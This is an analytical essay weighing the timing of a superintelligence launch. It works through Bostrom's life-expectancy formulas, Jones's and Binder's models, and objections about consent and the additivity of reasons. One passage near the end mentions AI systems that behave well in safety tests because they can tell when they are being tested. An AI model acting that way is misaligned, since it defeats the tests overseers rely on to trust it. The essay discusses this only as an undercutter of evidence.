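The general version needs four quantities. The yearly probability of death is m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. Someone whose yearly probability of death stays at m lives for another 1/m years on average, just as someone who rolls a die until it shows a six needs six rolls on average. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth q0/m0, and life after a successful launch is worth q1/m1. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, which means when

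x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

With m0 at 1/40, m1 at 1/1,400 and no change in quality, this gives 97 per cent again.

The threshold depends on how large the gain is compared with what people already have. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, it would rise to 67 per cent. If other medicine had already given everyone 1,000 years, and a successful launch added 400 more, the threshold would be only 29 per cent. The gain would be far larger than 20 years, but people would also have much more to lose.

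The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77 per cent. The result is the same if there is a one in ten chance that the treatment exists and everyone gets it if it does. So a small chance of a very long life can justify a large risk, provided that people value the thousandth extra year as much as the first.

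### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes a successful launch more likely, but some people die before the launch.

Take a launch that would kill everyone with probability p, and let r be the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Another year's wait makes success more likely by about r × p. The cost is that each person has a probability m0 of dying that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. A small credit, m1, offsets this cost, because people who wait get a year of ordinary life in the meantime. The gain equals the cost when

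p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

People should wait until the risk has fallen to this level, and launch at once if it is already lower. The table applies the formula to a case where launching today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
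| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast progress on safety both favour an early launch. If progress is slow, people die during the wait and the survivors face almost the same risk as before. If it is fast, the risk nearly disappears within a year or two, so there is no reason to wait longer. The longest waits come at rates in between, but from a starting risk of 50 per cent, no rate of progress justifies waiting ten years. A much longer delay makes sense only if the risk is very high and falls slowly. If a launch is 95 per cent likely to kill everyone and that risk falls by 1 per cent a year, people should wait about 31 years. If the risk is 99 per cent and never falls, they should never launch.

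These waits are probably too short, because the model's death rate is too high for the next few years. It gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The true number is about 62 million, or 0.76 per cent of the population, since most people alive are fairly young. With 0.76 per cent in the formula, the best wait at 5 per cent progress becomes 28 years instead of 9. That is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is somewhere in between.

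Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and his more elaborate models mostly favour a short pause at that point.

### Impatience, caution and the worst off

So far a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 present years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. Because discounting reduces the 1,400 years much more than the 40, the now-or-never threshold falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Discounting also lengthens the best wait, from 9 years to 15 if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year.

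If life after the launch is much better as well as longer, impatience can have the opposite effect, because people don't want to wait for the better life. When each later year is twice as good, the same 3 per cent discount shortens the best wait from 8.5 years to under 6. But Bostrom points out that however good the later life might be, people should still wait if the risk is high and falling quickly, since a better life also makes it more important to survive to reach it.

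Most people would also refuse a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom represents this caution by letting each extra year count for less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. This makes the best waits longer, but without discounting, the now-or-never threshold falls only from 97 to 93 per cent. On these estimates, people with 40 years left should still accept a coin toss that would give them 103 years or kill them. Many would surely refuse, and it is doubtful that estimates from ordinary health decisions apply to a life of 1,400 years.

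A stronger form of the same idea is that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. The average person in Bostrom's model is about 30 and will reach 70 anyway, so on this view superintelligence would offer that person hardly any extra time worth having. Bostrom thinks people find this view appealing because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year to have excellent health for the rest of it. Most of them therefore valued staying alive highly, even in poor health.

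Some people think benefits matter more when they go to the worst off. This view generally favours an earlier launch of superintelligence, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with ten years left could accept up to a 67 per cent risk of death to get them, but someone with sixty years left should accept only up to 25 per cent. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. If the worst off are instead those who have had the fewest years so far, the young get priority and the best launch date moves later. Bostrom rejects this way of counting. He thinks that if a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, the younger one has no stronger claim to the only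 dose.

### How much wealth is worth

Growth and survival can be put on one scale if we know how much risk of death people accept for more money. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, and each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says that he made up the 1 per cent figure.

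Estimates for the United States put a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. When it is worth ten, they should stop using AI.

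How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the curvature is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If the curvature is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, they shouldn't start at all with either curvature. At that risk, AI is worth using only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption, and a year of life is already worth at least that much.

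In Jones's second model, people either adopt AI and take a single risk of extinction, or turn it down for good. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
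|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A curvature of 2 limits how much good wealth can do. If death scores 0 and present American life scores 6, no amount of money can raise the score above 7. Infinite wealth could therefore justify at most a one in seven risk. Jones's figure is half that, because ordinary growth would bring people closer to 7 anyway.

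In Jones's model, longer lives are worth much more than higher incomes because their value has no upper limit. Halving the death rate would justify a 25 per cent risk even if AI made nobody richer. Bostrom's formula would allow a 50 per cent risk for a doubling of lifespan. Jones's figure is lower because he discounts the future.

Economists disagree about the right curvature, but Jones finds a value of 1 or less unappealing because people would then accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. If the curvature is 2 or more, growth gives people in rich countries only a weak reason to risk extinction, and cures provide most of the reason to take the risk. Jones notes that people with very little have more to gain from growth, so they could reasonably accept more risk.

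### Counting the people who come later

On the impersonal view, which counts the lives of all possible future people, extinction would mean the loss of far more than eight billion lives. Bostrom estimated the number of possible lives in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Even so, he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 per cent of all the possible lives.

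The same paper observed that anyone who cares only about existing people must balance safety against speed, because existing people can benefit from the new technology only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom's 2026 paper therefore develops an answer he sketched in 2003.

The ten million years should not be taken as a recommended delay, because something else could destroy humanity in that time. Binder's 2021 timing model accounts for this. In the model, superintelligence might cause extinction at launch, but afterwards it would protect humanity from other causes of extinction. If those other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent.

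Binder's formula is nearly the same as Bostrom's. The main difference is that m0 is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, rather than the yearly chance that a person dies. At the same rate of progress, people following Bostrom's formula would launch once the risk fell to 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, people who care about humanity's survival should wait 38 years, and people who care only about their own should wait 9. A government that faced a 1 per cent yearly chance of destruction would launch once the risk fell to about 9 per cent. Binder therefore worries that safety research could backfire by making a launch attractive to selfish actors while it was still too dangerous for humanity.

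His model does not support a permanent ban. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching. The impersonal view can therefore favour waiting much longer to build superintelligence while still counting against never building it.

Jones gets a result that seems to conflict with this. With a curvature of 2 and infinite wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the largest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings only wealth. But it raises that risk from 30 to 91 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, because every later generation would live twice as long and the population would keep growing faster. However, people in this model who turn AI down never get another chance. If they merely delayed it, most later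 generations would still have the longer lives. The 91 per cent figure is therefore a reason to prefer building AI to never building it, but it is little help in deciding whether to build it now. Jones adds that delay may be best if safety work can reduce the risk.

Someone could also give future people only a little weight. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, they would then wait about 22 years instead of 9, which halves the risk at launch from 32 to 16 per cent. A fairly small sacrifice reduces the risk this much because launching a few years before or after the best date hardly changes life expectancy.

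### Objections to the sum

Bostrom's critics object more to which considerations he includes than to his calculations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, calls Bostrom's statement that he is taking only the person-affecting view a "deniability clause". Häggström thinks it lets Bostrom argue for rushing ahead and then say, when challenged, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for later.

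In reply to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it could still be part of a more complex view, and that it is useful to study the parts separately. He also pointed to his earlier papers, which take the impersonal view. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted there, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says the matching impersonal analysis might never get done.

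Philosophers often work out what follows from views they don't hold, so this is a fair defence of the research, but it is a weaker defence of Bostrom's presentation. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but he also offers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical implication. Someone who took away only the slogan would not learn that it depends on leaving out future generations.

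Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would reject the question rather than say 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Bostrom allows for people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But this concern covers only people now alive, and many people also want humanity to continue after them.

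Bostrom replied on LessWrong that governments usually take an even narrower view than his, since they do little for people in other countries and very little for people in the far future. A critic answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom said they spend much less on these than on the present population. Both could be right, because people can care much less about the future than about themselves and still care enough to change the answer. Giving up a tenth of one's life expectancy was enough to more than double the wait.

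Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A sum of life-years can't represent consent, because it counts a death the same whether or not the person agreed to the risk. Anyone who objects to imposing risk without consent would have to apply that objection separately, as a limit on how people may act on the result.

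Another commenter on LessWrong objected to the 97 per cent figure directly. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the share of people who die. His calculation therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a launch that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet the first is worse to anyone who cares at all about future people, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

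Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models add some of what it leaves out. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. And a lottery that kills some people and spares others leaves them very unequal, whereas extinction does not.

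The first part of this reply is correct, but the commenter could answer that the later models also accept large risks. With the risk starting at 50 per cent and falling by 5 per cent a year, people launch when it is still 32 per cent. The second part is less convincing. A company that launches a system it thinks may kill everyone is doing more than allowing technology to advance, so it would need further justification for imposing the risk.

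The same commenter suspected that the model would postpone the launch forever. People alive next year will also have about 40 years left on average, so if the model favors waiting now, it might favor waiting every year. But the formula sets the same level of risk for launching every year, and if the risk really falls, it will reach that level. If the risk never falls, the formula implies launching either at once or never.

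Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. For example, rulers who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In Bostrom's model, the worst outcome is immediate death. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the now-or-never threshold would drop from 97 to 49 per cent.

Bostrom also notes that his threshold refers to the risk that people die, and that some or all of them might survive even if nobody controlled the superintelligence. The tolerable risk of losing control could therefore be higher than 97 per cent. Whether this makes the launch more attractive depends on how the survivors would live.

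### Which inputs reverse the result?

The next table changes one assumption of Bostrom's basic model at a time, except in the last row, which uses Binder's model. In every case the risk from AI falls by 5 per cent a year.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years without AI, 1,400 with it | 97% | 9 years | none |
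| AI adds only 20 years | 33% | 30 years | none |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 44% | 15 years | none |
| Other medicine already gives 1,000 years | 29% | 88 years | 57 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | anything below 100% | 64 years | 32 years |

If the risk of death is 10 per cent, launching today is better than never launching in every row, and in the first three rows people should launch at once. A smaller gain or some impatience makes a large difference when the risk is 50 per cent, but not when it is 10 per cent.

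Even at 10 per cent, counting future generations turns an immediate launch into a delay of decades. So does giving people another way to live very long lives, because they can then wait. Bostrom agrees that good anti-ageing medicine would push the best date back considerably. If people knew that a treatment within five years would cut the rate of ageing by 90 per cent, he says, it might make sense to launch in fifty years. The effect is much smaller when he adds impatience and a better life after the launch. With a 3 per cent discount and later years twice as good, the 88 years in the table become 19.

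A critic on LessWrong objected that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because much depends on that likelihood. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, and that treatments might be too expensive to help most of the world. He allowed that AI short of superintelligence might speed up progress.

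A third change reverses the now-or-never verdict. If AI would make people richer but not help them live longer, and the curvature of utility is 2 or more, Jones's cut-offs are all below 10 per cent, so a 10 per cent risk of extinction would be too high even in exchange for infinite wealth.

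## Can one consideration settle the question alone?

Bostrom, Jones and Binder let gains and risks offset each other, but much of the public argument about advanced AI appeals to a single reason. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though Bostrom doesn't present the paper as an overall verdict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell accuses technology executives of gambling recklessly with humanity's future, as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Both Clark's heading and Russell's charge make one consideration, either the lives saved or the danger of extinction, sound like enough to settle the matter.

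A single reason could settle the choice if it has *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of anything on the other side can outweigh it. The name comes from dictionaries, where every word that begins with A precedes every word that begins with B, whatever letters follow. A reason could also rest on an *absolute constraint*, a rule that forbids some kind of act whatever the consequences. Or it could have ordinary weight and still win, because the outcome it concerns is so probable or so large that the other reasons make no difference.

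### Extinction at any probability

If avoiding extinction has lexical priority over cures and growth, nobody should launch a superintelligence that would certainly kill everyone, however many diseases it would have cured. It is less clear what this priority implies if the launch only might kill everyone. Huemer (2010) considers three answers in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* and finds serious faults in all of them.

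The strictest answer is to allow no chance of extinction at all, but this rule forbids every option, so it can't help anyone to choose. Almost everything people do has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction. An airliner could carry the first passenger with a virus that kills everyone, a vaccine laboratory could let such a virus escape, and a nuclear power programme could help a government to build bombs. Giving up vaccines could also end in disaster, and so could giving up AI, since it might have stopped a pandemic or an asteroid.

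The most lenient answer is that the priority applies only when extinction is certain. It would then never apply, because nobody can justifiably be certain what superintelligence will do.

That leaves a threshold, which Russell proposes in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The same article gives estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from people who run AI companies: 25 per cent from Amodei, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Those factors are consistent with a 10 per cent risk spread over a century. If a single launch carried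 that risk, it would be at least ten million times his limit. Koch adds in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to prove that the risk is below the limit before they release a system.

A threshold permits air travel and nuclear power, but Huemer shows that it creates a puzzle about how to count actions. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and ten companies each plan a launch with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each launch is below the limit, but together they carry a risk of about 8.6 per cent. It seems that each company may launch but that all ten may not. In Huemer's example of criminal courts, if it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, a court might still convict when guilt is probable enough, but a system that convicts thousands of people on that basis is almost certain to punish some innocent people.

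A defender of the threshold could apply it to the total risk from everything humanity does, so that all companies share one limit. That seems right for AI, but whether one company's launch is permissible then depends on how much risk everyone else has already taken. Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), is more hopeful than Huemer and argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance about risk. Part of his solution is to ignore risks that are small enough.

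Ignoring tiny risks lets a rule that puts survival first permit airliners, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban on AI, because engineered pandemics and some other dangers are too probable to ignore. Under that rule, people should choose whichever course makes extinction least likely, which in Binder's model is a long delay, not a permanent ban. Cures and growth would matter only for breaking ties.

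### Risk without consent

An absolute constraint against imposing a risk of death forbids imposing one on an unwilling person, even to reduce total deaths. If the constraint covers every risk, however small, it forbids driving and flying as well as AI development. It even forbids making toast, which in an example from Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* exposes someone else to a tiny risk of dying in a fire. It would also stop polio vaccination in places that use the oral vaccine, which contains a live, weakened virus that can spread to people who never agreed to take it and, in very rare cases, paralyse one of them.

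Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. According to Stockholm University's account of the debate, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that avoiding it requires a threshold here as well. A threshold suits opponents of AI, because the risk from making toast is far below any plausible one and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is far above it. They can fly and vaccinate their children while still holding that no company may take such a risk with other people's lives.

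But a fixed threshold gives the wrong answer when people are already in great danger. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly destroy the Earth, and the only rocket that could deflect it has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone instead. Few people would say that somebody's objection rules out launching it. So the acceptable risk has to rise with the danger people would otherwise face. Opponents of AI can rightly answer that humanity faces no comparable danger today, but that answer relies on a judgement about how strong the reasons for building AI are, and an absolute constraint was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

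The constraint could instead cover only intended harm. Huemer discusses a military pilot who bombs a target knowing that civilians may die, but without intending to kill them. Even if the pilot doesn't know who is in the building, he seems to know what he intends, so an absolute rule against intentionally harming innocent people would not condemn every risky act. But it would not condemn AI developers either, because they don't intend to kill anyone.

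Häggström criticised Bostrom for ignoring consent, but he doesn't treat consent as an absolute requirement. He accepts that asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, "which even I might say is a bit much", and he asks for a solid majority instead. A majority vote could satisfy a demand for a fair procedure but not an absolute right to consent, because it would still expose billions of people to a risk they had voted against. As a demand for a fair procedure, the objection would be enough to stop companies from launching advanced AI without asking anyone, but it leaves open how people should vote.

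### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, each day of delay would seem to result in more deaths than most wars cause in a year.

Yet people accept delays that lead to deaths in other cases. During an epidemic, people die every day that a vaccine trial continues, but hardly anyone thinks regulators should therefore skip the trial. The trial may reveal a danger, and a harmful vaccine given to everyone could kill more people than the delay.

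Bostrom's timing model makes the same comparison for AI. About 1 in 48,000 people die each day, so waiting a day saves lives on average if that day's safety work lowers the chance that a launch kills everyone by more than 1 in 48,000. These deaths therefore settle the question only if the launch is already very safe or if waiting would hardly make it safer.

### A future that outweighs everything

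The future is so large that its size can seem decisive even without any special priority. Häggström quotes Bostrom's claim in a 2013 paper that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. This implies that at least ten thousand trillion future lives are at stake. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking the claim literally.

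On these figures, a health ministry should cancel a vaccination programme that will save ten million children to fund any project that lowers the risk of extinction by more than one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Nobody could measure so small a change, or even check that the project was lowering the risk and not raising it. Huemer describes a similar result for Parfit's view that the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, outweighs any quantity of lesser goods. Combined with zero tolerance for risk, that view would require spending all charitable money on the search for new masterpieces and none on the poor.

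A few people accept these results. Even for them, the size of the future doesn't settle what to do about AI. An optimist can argue that AI would protect that future from war and disease, and a pessimist can argue that AI is the main threat to it. The number of future lives makes the answer more important, but the right answer depends on how likely each outcome is. So one consideration can be far larger than all the others and still not settle the question.

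### Why one reason at a time is not enough

People often test a reason by imagining a case where it is the only consideration. You surely wouldn't press a button whose only effect was a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, so a 1 per cent risk looks decisive against AI. Likewise, if a warehouse held a safe cure for cancer, you surely wouldn't let anyone keep it locked for another day, so delaying AI by even a day looks indefensible.

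Philosophers use this method too. James Rachels imagined two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One does so, while the other finds the boy already drowning and stands by. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan criticised such reasoning in *The additive fallacy* (1988). As Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Kagan objects that this reasoning relies on an unstated assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Without that assumption, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases could make a large difference in another, because it may interact with the other factors present.

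The table shows how cures and control interact. It uses Bostrom's figures for the average number of years people would have left after a launch, and assumes that everyone dies immediately if control fails.

| | Medicine succeeds | Medicine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Control holds | 1,400 years | 40 years |
| Control fails | 0 years | 0 years |

Success in medicine adds 1,360 years if control holds and nothing if it fails. Keeping control adds 1,400 years if medicine succeeds and 40 if it doesn't. How much cures weigh therefore depends on what happens to control. If medicine is sure to succeed and control has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the average is 700 years. Adding the full 1,360 years for cures to people's present 40, then deducting half of those 40 for the danger, wrongly gives 1,380.

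The button and warehouse cases are both misleading because each leaves out either the gain or the danger. Nobody gains anything from taking the risk with the button, and the cure in the warehouse is known to be safe. The cases show that danger and gain both matter, but not how much each matters when one choice involves both.

### Reasons that depend on their surroundings

Jonathan Dancy makes a more radical claim, which he calls the holism of reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason for the opposite. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. The fact that an act is illegal is usually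 a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting an unjust law it can be a reason to do it.

An AI system's obedience can also count for or against building it, depending on who owns it. If a hospital owns a system that does exactly what its owner says, the system's obedience is a reason to switch it on. The same obedience is a reason to keep the system off if its owner is a dictator, because he would no longer need soldiers who might refuse his orders.

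Not everyone accepts holism about the most basic reasons. W. D. Ross thought that some features, such as breaking a promise, always count against an act, even when other duties outweigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes him as believing in general principles about these separate duties, but not about what one ought to do overall. A follower of Ross could say that obedience was never the basic reason. On this view, the hospital's system is favoured because it heals people and the dictator's is opposed because it oppresses them, and healing always counts in favour and oppression always counts against. This is a reasonable reply, but people who argue about AI usually cite facts such as obedience, which count in favour in some cases and against in others.

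Other facts change the strength of a reason without reversing it. Suppose an AI system behaves well in every safety test, which is a reason to trust it. If its developers then learn that it can tell when they are testing it, its good behaviour shows much less about what it will do elsewhere. This discovery is an undercutter, since it weakens the reason for trust without showing that the system is dangerous. Häggström mentions growing evidence that current AI systems are beginning to recognise their situation in this way.

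An intensifier, by contrast, makes another reason count for more. A flaw in a system, even a small one, counts more heavily against releasing it if nobody could switch the system off afterwards. Yet being impossible to switch off might do no harm in a flawless system. Undercutters and intensifiers fit badly in a list of pros and cons, because neither need be a pro or a con itself.

Raz's exclusionary reasons interfere with adding in a different way, by removing other reasons from the decision without weakening them. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that Raz used them to explain legitimate authority but also thought them common outside the law. She examines whether they explain how duties differ from ordinary reasons. In one of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife to consider only their son's interests when choosing the boy's school. Private school fees would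 prevent Colin from writing a book, and if he counted that, his reasons overall would favour a state school. But his promise excludes the book, and the remaining reasons favour the private school.

Suppose an official must decide whether a company may launch an AI system, and has a duty to ignore the company's profits. Cures weigh 30 in favour of the launch, profits 25 in favour, and danger 40 against. All the reasons together favour the launch by 55 to 40, but the official must leave out the profits, and so ought to refuse it by 40 to 30. Some critics of Raz say that such a duty is just another strong reason against the launch, to be weighed with the rest. On their account, large enough profits would outweigh the duty, whereas on Raz's account the size of the profits is irrelevant.

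This offers a better way to defend the consent objection. Its supporters could say that until people agree to the risk, a developer may not act for the sake of the benefits to others, however large. They would not need to claim that consent outweighs a billion lives, but they would still have to explain why these benefits are excluded when the benefits of vaccines and electricity are not.

### Can the weights still be added?

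Some philosophers think that all these examples misdescribe the reasons, and that the weights add up once the reasons are described correctly. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, provided we start from what is good for its own sake.

Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* gives an example. Two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, control a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. Both are up, and the bomb explodes only if they differ. Two villains, each unaware of the other, plan to flip one switch each at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do. Adding fixed weights cannot give that result, because if each villain's success counts towards panic, two successes should count even more. But a defender of addition can reply that the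 real reason to panic is the explosion, and that the villains matter only because of their effect on it.

A similar case could arise with AI. Two rival states may be safest when both have superintelligence or neither does, and in most danger when only one has it. The fact that a rival has built it would then have no fixed weight as a reason to build. The danger that one state will dominate the other might have a fixed weight, so that danger is the reason to weigh.

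Keeling thinks that a deeper problem remains. In the additive model he examines, a condition counts for an act when it is met and equally against it when it isn't. Suppose a launch is permissible only if the system is safe and the public has agreed. The model can give this result only if the two conditions have equal weight, so that they cancel when only one is met. Both conditions are then necessary if the model forbids the launch in a tie, but either is enough if it permits the launch. Real cases include both kinds, and no single rule for ties can represent both. Adding a standing reason against launching, strong enough that only both conditions together can outweigh it, does seem to handle the launch, although Keeling argues that no plausible modification of the model escapes the dilemma.

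Brown defends addition more generally. He argues that many of the supposed counterexamples count something twice. If the value of two facts together were always the sum of their separate values, any fact combined with itself would have twice its own value, which is possible only if that value is zero. The parts must therefore not overlap. In the table of cures and control, we can count 40 years for humanity's survival and a further 1,360 for medicine's success given that humanity survives, which add up to 1,400.

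So the weights can be added, but we still can't judge each reason separately. Brown argues that almost any ranking of complete outcomes can be written as a sum of this kind, and that additivity therefore rules out very little. Calculating the 1,360 required already knowing how long people would live in each complete outcome. Someone weighing the reasons for and against creating advanced AI must likewise work out how they combine before adding them.

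### When catastrophe is nearly certain

The interaction between cures and control also explains how one consideration could be enough. If control is almost sure to fail, nearly everything else AI might bring loses almost all its value. At a 99 per cent risk of death, the 1,400 years shrink to an average of 14, fewer than the 40 people already have. Someone who believes the risk is that high can oppose creating AI without calling cures unimportant or giving survival lexical priority.

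Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of case against building superintelligence now. Bostrom observes that, in their view, creating it would be far worse than sentencing all of humanity to death, since people sentenced to death in the United States survive about 22 years on average and only 16 per cent of the sentences end in execution. If they are right about how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, they are right to oppose building it now. Their position also has no strange consequences in ordinary life. Someone who refuses to board a plane that will almost certainly crash can happily take the next one. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares can support vaccines and nuclear power, and hope that people will one day build superintelligence safely.

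For someone who cares about later generations or expects medicine to lengthen lives without superintelligence, the probability of catastrophe doesn't have to be quite so high to settle the question against launching. Either view makes Bostrom's 97 per cent threshold a poor guide to when to launch. Conversely, if the chance of catastrophe were close to zero, and people could share the benefits fairly and had agreed to the launch, the daily deaths would be a nearly conclusive reason to hurry. People who think one consideration settles the matter may therefore be combining ordinary weights with an extreme probability, and answering them requires disputing that probability.

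In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (2007), Yudkowsky distinguishes questions of fact from choices about what to do. On a question of fact, such as whether life on Earth arose by natural selection, we should expect strong evidence on only one side. An action with many effects is different, because there is no reason for the effects to be all good or all bad. His example is a proposal to let shops sell banned products. He had remarked that some poor and badly educated mother of five would buy a sulphuric acid drink for her arthritis and die, and people took him to be arguing for regulation. He says he was only stating a fact, which supporters of the shops should also accept. He thinks people deny the drawbacks of policies they favour because they treat arguments as soldiers and don't want to help the enemy.

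Whether superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone is a question of fact, but deciding whether to build it means weighing many effects. A pessimist can therefore think the evidence of danger is overwhelming and still admit that a ban would let patients die whom AI could have saved. An optimist can likewise admit that superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky says that a policy's benefits can still far outweigh its harms, or the reverse, and warns against assuming that the wise position is exactly halfway between the two camps.

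Even on the factual question, the evidence is unlikely to be as one-sided as the evidence for evolution. Schubert, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, attributes that one-sidedness to the effects of natural selection. It has left marks in fossils and living bodies, so evidence from many places points the same way. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so people have to estimate its dangers from weaker systems and from theory, and two careful people can reach very different probabilities from the same evidence.

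## Where do optimists and pessimists actually disagree?

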